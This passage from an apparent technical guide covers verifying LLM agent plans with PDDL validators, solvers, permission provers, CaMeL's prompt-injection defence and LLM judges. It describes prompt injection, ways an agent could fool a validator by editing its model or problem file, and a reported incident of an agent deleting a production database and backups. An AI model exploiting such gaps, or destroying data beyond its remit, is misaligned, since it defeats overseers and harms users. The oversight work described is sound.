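Not every solver accepts these constraints. Planning.wiki, a reference site for PDDL, rates support for them as medium and their usage as low. One workaround is to forbid customer data in the preconditions of `delete`, but then every action that can destroy a file needs the same guard, and somebody who adds an `overwrite` action may forget it. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner that learns during its search which states lead unavoidably to a forbidden condition. It often did better than translating the condition into an ordinary planning problem. Checking a plan is much easier than searching for one, because a validator computes every intermediate state anyway and only has to test the rule in each.

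### Effects missing from the model

The constraint protects the exports only from effects that the action model includes. Suppose the logs folder contains a link to the exports folder, like the links that led to the deletion of 48,000 files. If the model omits links, deleting the logs and the builds satisfies the constraint in the model, even though it destroys the exports in practice.

The domain can describe links with a predicate `(links-to ?f ?g)` and one more effect of `delete`:

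```
(forall (?g - folder)
  (when (links-to ?f ?g) (not (on-disk ?g))))
```

Deleting the logs now breaks the constraint. If the domain also has an action that removes a link at a cost of 1, the best plan is to remove the link and then delete the logs and the builds, at a total cost of 3. Weld and Etzioni call this option confronting. Without such an action, the best plan is to archive the exports at a cost of 5.

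One call can also destroy the backup that a rule relies on. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) recounts an April 2026 incident in which a company founder said a coding agent had deleted the production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Suppose a rule had required every record to be in the database or a backup. If the action model had listed only the database as deleted by the call, a validator would have approved the call.

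Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe several ways the model can cause problems for the person who writes the goal. It may have no predicate for some kind of damage, so nobody can write a rule against it directly. It may wrongly treat the damage as impossible, so a rule against it may not help. Or the person may misunderstand a predicate, for example how small an object must be to count as `small`. Klassen et al. expect more such mistakes when a program learns the model from data, because building a model by hand forces people to think about that part of the world. The same concern applies when an LLM writes the model, because a user who adds a rule about customer data may never have read the description of `delete`.

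*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) treats incomplete models as inevitable outside controlled settings. Finding the omissions that matter for the rules in force is a more realistic aim than building a complete model.

### Building models for real tools

A person or an LLM can write an action model from a tool's documentation. Tantakoun and colleagues' benchmark tested LLMs on whole domains. After correction, the effects scored an average of 61 to 70 out of 100 for agreement with the reference, depending on the method. Preconditions scored somewhat lower, probably because descriptions tend to state what an action does and leave its requirements implicit.

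More important for safety, the models used advanced constructs such as `forall` and `when` only if the prompt explicitly included them, and the effect that describes links needs both. The benchmark used 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones probably write better domains. But even a very good model may leave out the fact that deletion follows links if it isn't in the documentation.

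Developers can also write the description into the tool's code. ClauZ3, a Python checker for programs that agents write, reads preconditions and postconditions that developers attach to functions. It can try to prove them before the program runs or leave a library to enforce them during execution. Because the description sits next to the code, a developer who changes one is more likely to notice the other.

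Actions that call an LLM agent are the hardest to describe. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, use a PDDL planner to decide that a trip needs a flight and a hotel, and LLM agents to book them. A booking agent works with details that the planner's model lacks, such as prices, routes and check-in times. Its outcome can vary because it makes mistakes and because it is free to choose among flights. Daneshi and colleagues note that standard methods for planning with uncertain outcomes can't directly represent such choices. The planner may also depend on an agent's report of what happened, which can be wrong.

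A `clean-up` action that asks an LLM agent to remove old files has the same problem. The agent decides which files are old, so a cautious model of the action would have to include the possible deletion of any folder the agent can reach. Under the rule about customer data, no plan could then use `clean-up` unless something else kept the agent away from the exports.

Daneshi and colleagues also suggest that agents could propose additions to the planner's model when they have information it lacks. For example, an agent that discovered the link in the logs folder could report it. However, an agent that can change the model can also change what the validator approves. It could propose, for instance, that a deletion leaves customer data intact. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide whether to accept such proposals.

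### Testing the model against the tool

Benchmarks compare a generated domain with a reference domain, but a real tool rarely comes with one. Its observed behaviour has to serve instead. A basic test has four steps:

1. Set up a disposable copy of the environment and record its state, s.
2. Use the action model to compute the expected next state, γ(s, a).
3. Run the tool and record the state again.
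4. Compare the two results, including everything that should have stayed the same.

The last step needs a more detailed record than the model provides. If the test checks only that `(on-disk logs)` has become false, a deletion that removes the logs will pass even if it also removes the exports. Comparing complete file listings would reveal any missing files, including those for which the model has no predicate.

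Calling the tool when its preconditions don't hold is also a useful test. If a folder is missing, an archiving tool might create an empty archive. If the agent's software then recorded `(archived exports)` as true, the rule about customer data would appear to be satisfied even though the archive contained no data.

*Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that has much of what is needed to check an action model. It runs agents' actions in a transactional sandbox, an isolated environment that can keep or discard their changes, and infers what they did from processes, files and network calls. *Tether* uses these records to monitor agents, but they could also be used to find errors in an action model. A sandbox can't undo an email or a call to an outside service, so tools that do these things need test accounts or simulated services.

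Tests cover only the situations somebody tries. Deleting ordinary folders successfully, however many times, doesn't show what happens with linked folders, so the test set needs to include them, along with other awkward cases such as locked files and a full archive. Tests of LLM calls also need to be repeated, because the same input can produce different actions. Even after 300 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

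### Proving what an agent's permissions allow

Permissions can limit effects that nobody listed. If the agent has no permission to delete anything in the exports folder, a `clean-up` call can't delete anything there, whatever the LLM outputs. But when many rules interact, it can be hard to see whether the permissions are as narrow as intended.

Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, treats this as a problem for Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula. Let allowed(r) mean that the policy permits a request r, and let within(r) mean that r stays inside the boundary that the operator has set. Z3 searches for a request that satisfies

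allowed(r) ∧ ¬within(r).

If Z3 finds a request that the policy permits but the boundary doesn't, that request is an example of excessive access. If Z3 proves that there is none, the policy stays inside the boundary for every request that the formula can describe. For example, suppose the agent should delete only logs and builds, but the policy permits deleting any folder except the exports. The policy and the boundary agree on all three folders of the full disk, but Z3 would still return a counterexample, such as a request to delete a `backups` folder that doesn't exist yet.

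Several products now include such checks. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, has a policy prover that either proves that the modelled permissions stay within a boundary or identifies an action that exceeds it. ShoreGuard offers ready-made queries for sandbox policies, such as one that checks whether any file can change despite a read-only setting.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) applies the idea to edited rules. In its example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent rewrites it so that the production condition applies only to port 80. The new rule looks like a harmless simplification but opens port 443 everywhere. An equivalence check finds the difference without anyone having to think of the right test case.

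AWS released a preview of its own service, Greenlight, in December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that an LLM drafts the rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach resources it isn't approved to access. Before accepting a proposed rule, the company can see which past calls it would have blocked. This helps the company find rules that are too strict, but not prohibitions the LLM left out, because a missing rule blocks no calls. The service enforces the approved rules outside the agent's software, so the agent can't change them.

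Unlike a validated plan, which covers only its own steps, a permission proof covers every request the agent might make. But rules about single requests can't express that a copy must exist before a deletion. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) says that NVIDIA adopted the policy language Cedar partly because it offers a path to temporal policies. ClauZ3 analyses a program before it runs, so it can already prove some properties of a whole sequence of calls, such as that the program never spends more than $500 in total.

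Like plans, these proofs depend on a model. A policy may block every write request to GitHub's API and still let the `git` command connect to GitHub. An agent with a suitable access token can then upload changes through `git`, and a proof that models only the API doesn't cover this. Links on the disk cause a similar problem. A rule that checks only the folder named in a request would permit deleting the logs, even if the deletion followed the link into the exports. OpenShell applies its file controls in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a control can check each file that a command tries to delete.

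## Choosing whether a solver, a language model or both make the plan

Once the goal, the constraints and the action model exist, a solver, an LLM or a person can write the plan. A validator checks the plan the same way in each case, so an overseer with a good action model can catch an invalid plan from any of them. The choice of planner still matters because only some arrangements produce a formal model to check against, and some leave the planner much more freedom than others. In the full-disk example, 13 combinations of folders satisfy both the goal and the rule about customer data. A solver that guarantees the lowest-cost plan has to delete the logs and the builds, while an LLM could choose any of the 13 based on criteria that nobody wrote down.

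### A language model translates and a solver plans

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, kept the LLM out of the planning itself. Their system works in three steps:

1. The LLM reads a description of the task, along with a worked example from the same domain, and writes the PDDL problem file.
2. A classical solver combines this file with a domain file that a human expert wrote, and searches for a plan.
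3. The LLM translates the plan into ordinary language.

LLM+P's claim to correctness comes from the solver. Most classical planners are sound, meaning they return only valid plans, and complete, meaning they find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time. But the plan is valid only for the two files the solver receives, so a misread request still leads to the wrong plan. LLM+P also assumes that the expert's domain is accurate, that a worked example is available, and that the system can tell when a request needs a planner.

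Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 problems from each of seven domains. With a worked example, GPT-4 produced valid plans on its own for 24 of the 140 problems. With LLM+P, in which GPT-4 writes a problem file and a solver makes the plan, the total rose to 97, although the solver found a guaranteed optimal plan within the 200-second limit for only 64. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved none of the problems. Most of LLM+P's failures came from mistakes in the problem file. In the floor-painting domain, for example, GPT-4 left tiles unconnected, and all 20 problems failed.

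These figures are out of date, since current models translate explicit descriptions into PDDL with very few errors. The arrangement is still useful to an auditor because the two files and the solver's settings determine the plan, so the auditor can change one line and see what difference it makes. The weak point is the third step, where a fixed template would be safer than an LLM, as it is for reading a goal back.

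A solver also follows a faulty model exactly as written, which matters more when an LLM writes the domain as well. Suppose the LLM's definition of `delete` omits the effect of removing the folder from the disk. In that model, the exports are still on the disk after they are deleted, so the rule about customer data holds and the optimal plan is to delete them. A validator using the same model would approve the plan. A solver makes no use of names, but an LLM might well avoid this plan because the name "customer exports" suggests something worth keeping.

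*LODGE* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2025) gives this tendency to exploit flaws as one reason for letting an LLM plan in its robot system, where an LLM also writes the domain. Another reason is that a classical planner gives no feedback when a faulty domain makes the task unsolvable, while an LLM's failed plan gives the system something to diagnose. The system still runs a solver in parallel and shows the LLM any plan the solver finds as a suggestion. It then tests the chosen steps in a simulator, which can reveal an effect missing from both the model and the validator.

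### A language model proposes and critics reject

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the LLM guesses a complete plan and a set of critics examines it. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the LLM tries again. Hard critics, such as a plan validator or a program that adds up a budget, check correctness. Soft critics judge style or preferences and may themselves be LLMs. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

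In this design, a domain expert checks the action model once per domain, and the user helps complete the specification once per problem. Nobody steers the LLM between attempts, because that would take too much time on a complex problem and a person giving hints can supply the answer without noticing.

In the full-disk example, the LLM might first propose deleting the exports, and the validator would report that this breaks the rule about customer data. The LLM might then propose archiving the exports, which reaches the goal and breaks no rule. The loop would stop there with a plan of cost 5, although a plan of cost 2 exists. Getting the lower-cost plan requires adding a critic that rejects high-cost ones.

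Kambhampati and colleagues claim that any plan that comes out of the loop is sound, because the hard critics are sound. They don't claim completeness, which depends on whether the LLM ever proposes a suitable plan. The soundness claim depends on the critics' model being accurate and on the hard critics covering every requirement that matters.

The reported numbers are also historical, since they predate 2025. On average, about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 wrote by itself could be executed and reached the goal. With a validator's feedback, success reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics, a delivery domain. It reached only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with obfuscated names, where the LLM rarely produced a plausible candidate. On a travel-planning benchmark, the feedback loop raised success roughly sixfold from the 0.7% achieved by the best earlier method with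 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The claim in the paper's title, that LLMs can't plan, no longer holds. This does little to weaken the framework, because its guarantee comes from the critics, and a better LLM needs fewer attempts to pass their checks.

This arrangement gives an auditor a list of rejected plans with the reason for each rejection, which LLM+P doesn't provide. If the LLM proposed deleting the exports four times before giving up, the auditor can see that from the list but not from the accepted plan. But each new attempt also gives the LLM another chance to find a gap in the critics. If no critic covers links between folders, a plan that destroys the exports through a link will pass as soon as the LLM proposes it. The number of attempts is therefore worth recording alongside the final plan.

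### A program written before the agent reads any data

Agents that read emails and web pages are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text and the LLM may follow them. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to prevent this by settling the plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

The design builds on the Dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged LLM can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged LLM handles the quarantined LLM's output through references such as `$email-summary-1`, so it can have a summary shown to the user without reading the summary itself.

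*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and TechSpot describe how CaMeL extends this:

1. The privileged LLM turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined LLM whenever the program needs information from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and applies a security policy before every tool call. It can block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

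For the full disk, a simplified program might look like this, with invented function names:

```
notes = read_file("cleanup-notes.txt")
names = ask_quarantined("Which folders are safe to delete?", notes)
for name in names:
    if free_space() < 20:
        delete(name)
```

An auditor can tell from these five lines that the program deletes folders only if the notes list them, stops deleting once 20 GB is free, and never sends anything over the network. But the program doesn't specify which folders it will delete. If somebody has added the exports to the notes, `delete` may receive their name. The interpreter records that the name came from the notes, so a policy can block the call. Without such a policy, the call deletes the exports, even though the program's control flow hasn't changed.

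CaMeL's claim, unlike those of LLM+P and LLM-Modulo, is about security. It limits what injected text can make the agent do, but it doesn't ensure that the program does what the user wanted, because the privileged LLM can misread the request and write `delete("exports")` with no attacker involved. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that somebody has written suitable policies.

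According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use simulated accounts while attackers plant instructions in the data. Later tests also found that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks, but with a much larger drop in task performance. *ATrust* (2026) reports these results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model.

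| Simulated accounts | Tasks done under attack, no defence | Tasks done under attack, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 64.6% | 55.6% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Slack | 62.9% | 42.9% | 22.9% | 0% |
| Travel | 50.7% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Workspace | 67.7% | 44.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 37.0% | 10.8% | 0.2% |

CaMeL did worst on the travel tasks, where it cut the agent's usefulness by nine-tenths without stopping any more attacks, which almost never succeeded there even without it. This may be because travel choices depend heavily on data the privileged LLM cannot see when it writes the program. A current model would probably write better programs than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models still need some protection, however, since 8.3% of attacks in the same tests succeeded against an undefended Kimi K2.5.

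*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a rerun of CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks. With them off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. Randori, the system introduced in the same paper, matched the higher completion rate with its own policies on and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. CaMeL's loss of usefulness may therefore be due more to its particular policies and implementation than to the idea of tracking where data came from.

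The rerun also showed that the program isn't always fixed in advance. When a program fails, CaMeL has the privileged LLM write another. This retry loop runs outside the interpreter that enforces the policies, and each new attempt starts with no record of untrusted influence, even though it depends on error messages from the previous one. The data can therefore affect the new program. An overseer who approved the first program hasn't approved its replacement, so a retry should trigger a fresh review.

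A Python program is also harder to check than a list of PDDL actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python is hard to analyse without running it, because of features such as dynamic types and control flow that depends on exceptions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL has no language for stating properties of a whole execution, for example that every folder the program moves is eventually put back, and proposes using temporal logic for this. A CaMeL program also has no goal condition. It uses the test `free_space() < 20` to decide when to stop deleting, but it doesn't report a failure if it runs out of folders from the notes first.

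### A language model plans alone

The simplest arrangement is for the LLM to read the task and write the plan. This worked badly until 2025, and most of the literature on combining LLMs with solvers starts from that fact. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show how much LLMs have improved. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, some needing plans of more than 1,000 steps. The LLMs worked without tools, and the solvers had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The table shows how many problems each LLM and solver solved, first with ordinary names and then with every action, predicate and object name replaced by a random string.

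| Planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (solver) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (solver) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (solver) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of that competition, so an LLM has overtaken some of the best classical planners on this test. Models released since then are probably better. The results varied widely by domain. Gemini solved all 45 Spanner problems to Scorpion Maidu's 30, but only 16 Rovers problems to Scorpion Maidu's 31.

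Gemini's results with random names suggest that it does more than recall familiar solutions. In its reasoning, it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it did with the original names.

The LLM can still return an invalid plan or fail to find a plan that exists, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL, a standard validator, and discarded those that failed. They tested only whether plans were valid. Classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be optimal, and they use far less computing power.

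In March 2026, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues tested whether an LLM plans better when it can try each step and see the result (*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*). They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model chosen for its cost, on 102 Blocksworld problems with a limit of 180 seconds each. In the direct method, the model wrote a whole plan and started again without feedback if a validator rejected it. In the step-by-step method, the model chose one action at a time in a simulator, saw the new state, and could go back to the start.

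| Method | Solved | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward (solver) | 87 (85.3%) | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |

The step-by-step method solved three more problems than the direct method but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so chance could easily explain a difference of three. The step-by-step agent gave up on six problems after wrongly or prematurely judging that they had no solution, and the direct method solved four of them.

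Their explanation is that the simulator showed the model whether an action was allowed but not whether it brought the goal any closer. Coding agents benefit more from feedback because a failing test identifies a fault without relying on the model's own judgment. A larger model might use the simulator better, so the result is weak evidence about frontier systems. It does suggest that an overseer would gain little from using stepwise simulation to improve plans, although the recorded states may be useful for other purposes.

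La Malfa and colleagues compared newer models with and without a solver. In their system, LLM agents write and repair both PDDL files before a solver makes the plan. The first row below averages four domains from PlanBench, a set of classical planning problems. The other rows come from Google's Natural Plan benchmark.

| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with solver |
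|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four planning domains | 27.8% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The solver greatly improved GPT-5.4's results in the planning domains but made no difference to Gemini's, which were already close to perfect. It helped neither model much on the scheduling tasks, which mainly require satisfying several constraints at once rather than ordering many actions. A solver can also make results worse if the translation is poor. On hard problems in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, adding a solver lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%.

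Small differences in these scores are not meaningful because GPT-5-mini graded the answers inconsistently. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on one task varied by 12 points. The low trip-planning scores partly reflect the benchmark's odd rule that a travel day counts as a day in both places.

The old argument for solvers, that LLMs couldn't find plans, has become weak. A better argument for an overseer is that an optimal solver leaves the planner little discretion. If an LLM proposed archiving the exports and deleting the logs, at a cost of 6, a validator would accept the plan. A solver running on the same files would find a plan with a cost of 2, and the overseer could ask what the extra cost was for. The comparison wouldn't expose an agent with a hidden goal of deleting the logs, because the lowest-cost plan also deletes them.

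Where a reliable action model exists, developers can also run both a solver and language models, and check every plan with the same validator. In Göbel and colleagues' test, Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 problems, and the two LLM methods between them solved five of those. Running all three methods would have solved 92 problems, compared with 87 for Fast Downward alone.

### Tasks with no usable action model

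A solver needs an action model, and many of the tasks people give to agents don't have one. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, explain why, using tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps through their programming interfaces. Whether an agent can make a particular payment may depend on the app's response to an earlier call, so nobody can write down the initial state in full. A request to pay "all" friends covers an unknown number of people, which classical PDDL handles poorly. Much of the work is also reading results spread over several pages and converting one app's output into another's input, which is awkward to describe as planning actions.

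An agent clearing a disk has the same problem if the user asks it to "remove whatever we no longer need". No predicate in the domain means "no longer needed". Somebody could add one, but a person or an LLM would still have to decide which folders it applies to, and that decision is most of the task. An LLM can look at the folders, judge which are still needed and adapt when it finds something unexpected. A solver given a crude model would return a plan with a proof that it is valid in that model, but the proof would do little to show that the plan meets the user's request.

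Katz and colleagues would rather use LLMs in advance, to write a solver, a PDDL model or a reusable program for a whole family of tasks, than have an LLM improvise each time. People can test and maintain the result, and running it needs few or no further LLM calls. Katz and colleagues expect programs to suit apps best, because a program can loop over results and look things up as it runs. A reusable program would also help an overseer, because one careful review could cover hundreds of runs if the tasks really are alike.

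*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses a similar approach for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The LLM writes the whole plan before it sees the screen, with branches for what it might find there. At each branch, a separate model reads the screen and reports whether an expected condition holds. An auditor can read every path in advance, but the plan doesn't cover situations the LLM failed to anticipate, such as an unexpected dialog box.

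For truly open-ended work, an LLM may have to do the planning, but a partial action model can still cover some of the actions. A disk agent could decide freely which folders look unneeded, while the action model covers only `delete`, `archive` and the rule about customer data. The overseer would have no guarantee that the plan achieves the user's purpose, but could still check the actions that cause permanent damage.

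### The systematic review of 2026

The review by Dantas and colleagues is the broadest attempt to assess this field. They searched six databases in May 2026 for work since 2022 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the plans of LLM agents. After removing duplicates, they screened 71 records by title and abstract, read 47 papers in full and kept 38. They classified each study by the stage it addressed, when checking happened and the formal method it used. Because the studies measured such different things, the review compares them in prose instead of pooling their results.

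Its main conclusion is that no approach combines five properties: soundness, completeness, scalability, correct meaning and preserved usefulness. Static checks are limited to workflows defined in advance, while model checking, which explores all the states a system can reach, becomes unmanageable for long plans. Monitors that run alongside an agent are practical but look only one or a few steps ahead. Using an LLM as a judge scales well but provides no guarantees.

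This is plausible and fits the systems described above, but the evidence for it is weaker than the format suggests. The 38 studies don't include LLM+P, LLM-Modulo or CaMeL. The review doesn't score each study on the five properties, and it uses "completeness" inconsistently. In one place the word means covering a whole plan rather than single actions, and in another it means that the specification captures all the requirements. Neither matches its meaning in planning, where a complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists.

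Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine specific claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Seven received the lowest grade, Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Most of the seven rest on a single study. The other two received Moderate. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and the other is that LLMs write grammatically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time. The grades are generous because every claim started at High, whereas GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low. Dantas and colleagues did not grade the conclusion about the five properties.

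One reviewer, Dantas, did the original screening. In September 2026 he and two co-authors tested it by repeating the search and independently screening 37 records. They agreed well with one another, but all three accepted 11 records that the review had missed, ten of which were already available at the time of the first search. One of these was La Malfa and colleagues' system, which does combine an LLM with a solver and a validator. All three also rejected three studies that the review had included. Nobody repeated the full-text reading or the data extraction. A finding that something is absent from the literature is especially sensitive to missing studies, so this one is best taken as a description of the 38 papers.

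## Checking the plan before the agent acts

Current language models find valid plans about as often as good solvers do, but only a solver's plan is guaranteed to be valid, so a language model's plan needs a separate check. In the full-disk example, the check should pass the plan that deletes the logs and builds and stop the plan that deletes the customer exports, before any command runs.

### How a validator works

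Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the standard validator for PDDL plans. They first developed it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions and applies its effects, then tests the goal. A constraint, such as the rule about customer data, adds a test in the initial state and after every action. Here is the check of the plan that deletes the logs and the builds.

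| After | Free space | Still on the disk | Rule about customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 GB | logs, builds, exports | holds |
| Delete logs | 12 GB | builds, exports | holds |
| Delete builds | 27 GB | exports | holds |

The goal requires 20 GB, so the plan is valid. The plan that deletes the exports also reaches the goal, but it breaks the rule at its only step, so the validator rejects it. A plan that deleted the logs twice would fail earlier, at the second deletion's precondition, because the logs would no longer be on the disk.

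When a plan fails in this way, VAL identifies the first action whose preconditions don't hold, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains. It can also list what would have to change, which Howey and colleagues derive from the form of the failed condition. Every false part has to become true if the condition joins its parts with "and", but one is enough if it joins them with "or". "If X then Y" is treated as "not X, or Y".

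This method gives three ways to satisfy the rule about customer data: the exports are on the disk, they are in the archive, or they are not customer data. No action in the domain changes what counts as customer data, so a plan can't use the last option. But an agent with write access to the problem file could remove the fact `(customer-data exports)`, which is one more reason to prevent the agent from changing the validator's files.

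Checks become harder when quantities change continuously. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition, t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0, that must hold for all times t between 0 and 3. It holds at both ends, where the expression equals 1 and 73, but fails at t = 1, where the expression equals −1. Similarly, if other programs kept writing logs during a long archive job, the disk could fill up halfway through and still have 30 GB free at the end. To detect such failures, a validator has to find every point where the expression crosses zero, so VAL accepts only functions that it can analyse, such as polynomials.

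The validator can also have bugs. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that a validator deserves more trust than a planner because it is simpler, but that VAL has lost some of this advantage because its rules for actions with durations are complicated and its C++ code is hard to inspect. The paper presents an alternative validator with a machine-checked proof that it follows a short written definition of a valid plan. For a model as small as the disk's, a developer could write a second validator in an afternoon and compare the results.

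### Why checking is easier than planning

If the disk held 40 folders instead of three, and each could be on the disk, in the archive or gone, there would be 3⁴⁰ combinations, or about 12 quintillion. A solver has to find a sequence of steps that leads to a suitable combination, while a validator only has to check the sequence it receives. That sequence has at most 40 steps because each folder can leave the disk only once.

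VAL's advice for repairing a plan describes the conditions that a better plan must meet but not the actions that would achieve them. Howey and colleagues note that working out those actions is as hard as planning in the worst case. An overseer's software can leave that work to whatever wrote the plan and check the next attempt.

As in the LLM-Modulo loop, checking the plan first works even when the planner is unreliable. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a block-stacking robot that executes only approved plans. The robot never executes an invalid plan, no matter how many the LLM writes.

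A validator checks a plan by running it through the planning model, so it can't confirm that no plan exists. This matters when an agent reports that a task is impossible, or fails to notice that it is. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of which had no solution. The models recognised an impossible task in under 10% of attempts. A solver that searches every possibility can determine whether a plan exists, and other programs can then check its proof.

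The same experiment supports asking for a complete plan before the first action. The researchers validated every step against a PDDL model of the task that the LLMs couldn't see. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the system had to write the whole plan first, but no configuration solved more than 40% when agents acted one step at a time. An action with unmet preconditions ended the attempt, and most failed attempts ended that way. The agents could look at the current state before each action, but they usually didn't.

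Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, given enough calls, acting step by step is never harder than planning everything in advance, because an agent acting step by step can always write a full plan first and then carry it out. The agents they tested failed to use this advantage. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer ones would probably score higher in both settings.

### Language models as judges

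Many tasks have no action model, so developers often ask a language model to judge the plan instead. An LLM judge can read a policy in ordinary language, and it might object to a deletion based on the name "customer exports" alone.

LLM judges tend to approve bad plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan, criticise it and try again until it judged the plan correct or had used up ten rounds. On problems with three to seven blocks, this raised the share of valid plans from 57.2% to 79.5%. With VAL as the critic in the same loop, the share reached 92.7%. The model's most common mistake as a judge was to accept an invalid plan, and it very rarely rejected a valid one. That bias is acceptable when the only aim is a higher planning score, but an overseer should err towards rejecting plans.

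The wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference. The researchers removed parts of the prompt one after another, on a separate set of 1,000 problems where about 56% of first attempts were valid.

| Instructions to the judge | Valid plans at the end |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% |
| Without the definitions of the actions | 74.4% |
| Also without the steps for checking an action | 64.0% |
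| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% |

With the shortest instructions, the judge added almost nothing. It was useful to the extent that it wrote out the validator's procedure step by step, checking each action's preconditions and working out the next state. If the action definitions can be put in the prompt, they can also be given to a validator, which won't make mistakes in tracking the state partway through the plan.

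Other tests found judges somewhat better or worse, depending on the model and the task:

- In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), o4-mini found 80% of the faults in plans for household tasks, and 93% of its objections were correct. DeepSeek-R1 made no false objections but found only 68% of the faults.
- On open-ended web tasks, the researchers behind *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) agreed with an LLM judge on whether a step had achieved its purpose in 41 of 50 cases, and with its final verdict in 43 of 50.
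- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters whether candidate answers to planning questions were valid. On average, the models were right half the time. A simple classifier that read their internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the models often failed to use information they had.

Judges are also inconsistent. When La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a judge, it gave different grades to the same answers. They warn that a judge may be unable to solve the task itself, and so unable to tell a good solution from a bad one.

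Frontier models are probably much better judges than most of these. Huang and colleagues found that models get better at checking whether an action is allowed and what it changes when they are larger and reason for longer. But an LLM judge also reads whatever the planner wrote, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that such judges are lenient and sensitive to framing. If a plan called its first step "remove redundant exports", a judge might accept that the exports were redundant, while a validator would check only the action itself, `(delete exports)`.

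When both a judge and a validator are available, it makes sense to let the judge object to a plan but not approve one that the validator has rejected. The judge can then catch problems that the validator has no rule for, and a lenient judge can't let through a plan that breaks an existing rule.

### Soteria's rules and branching plans

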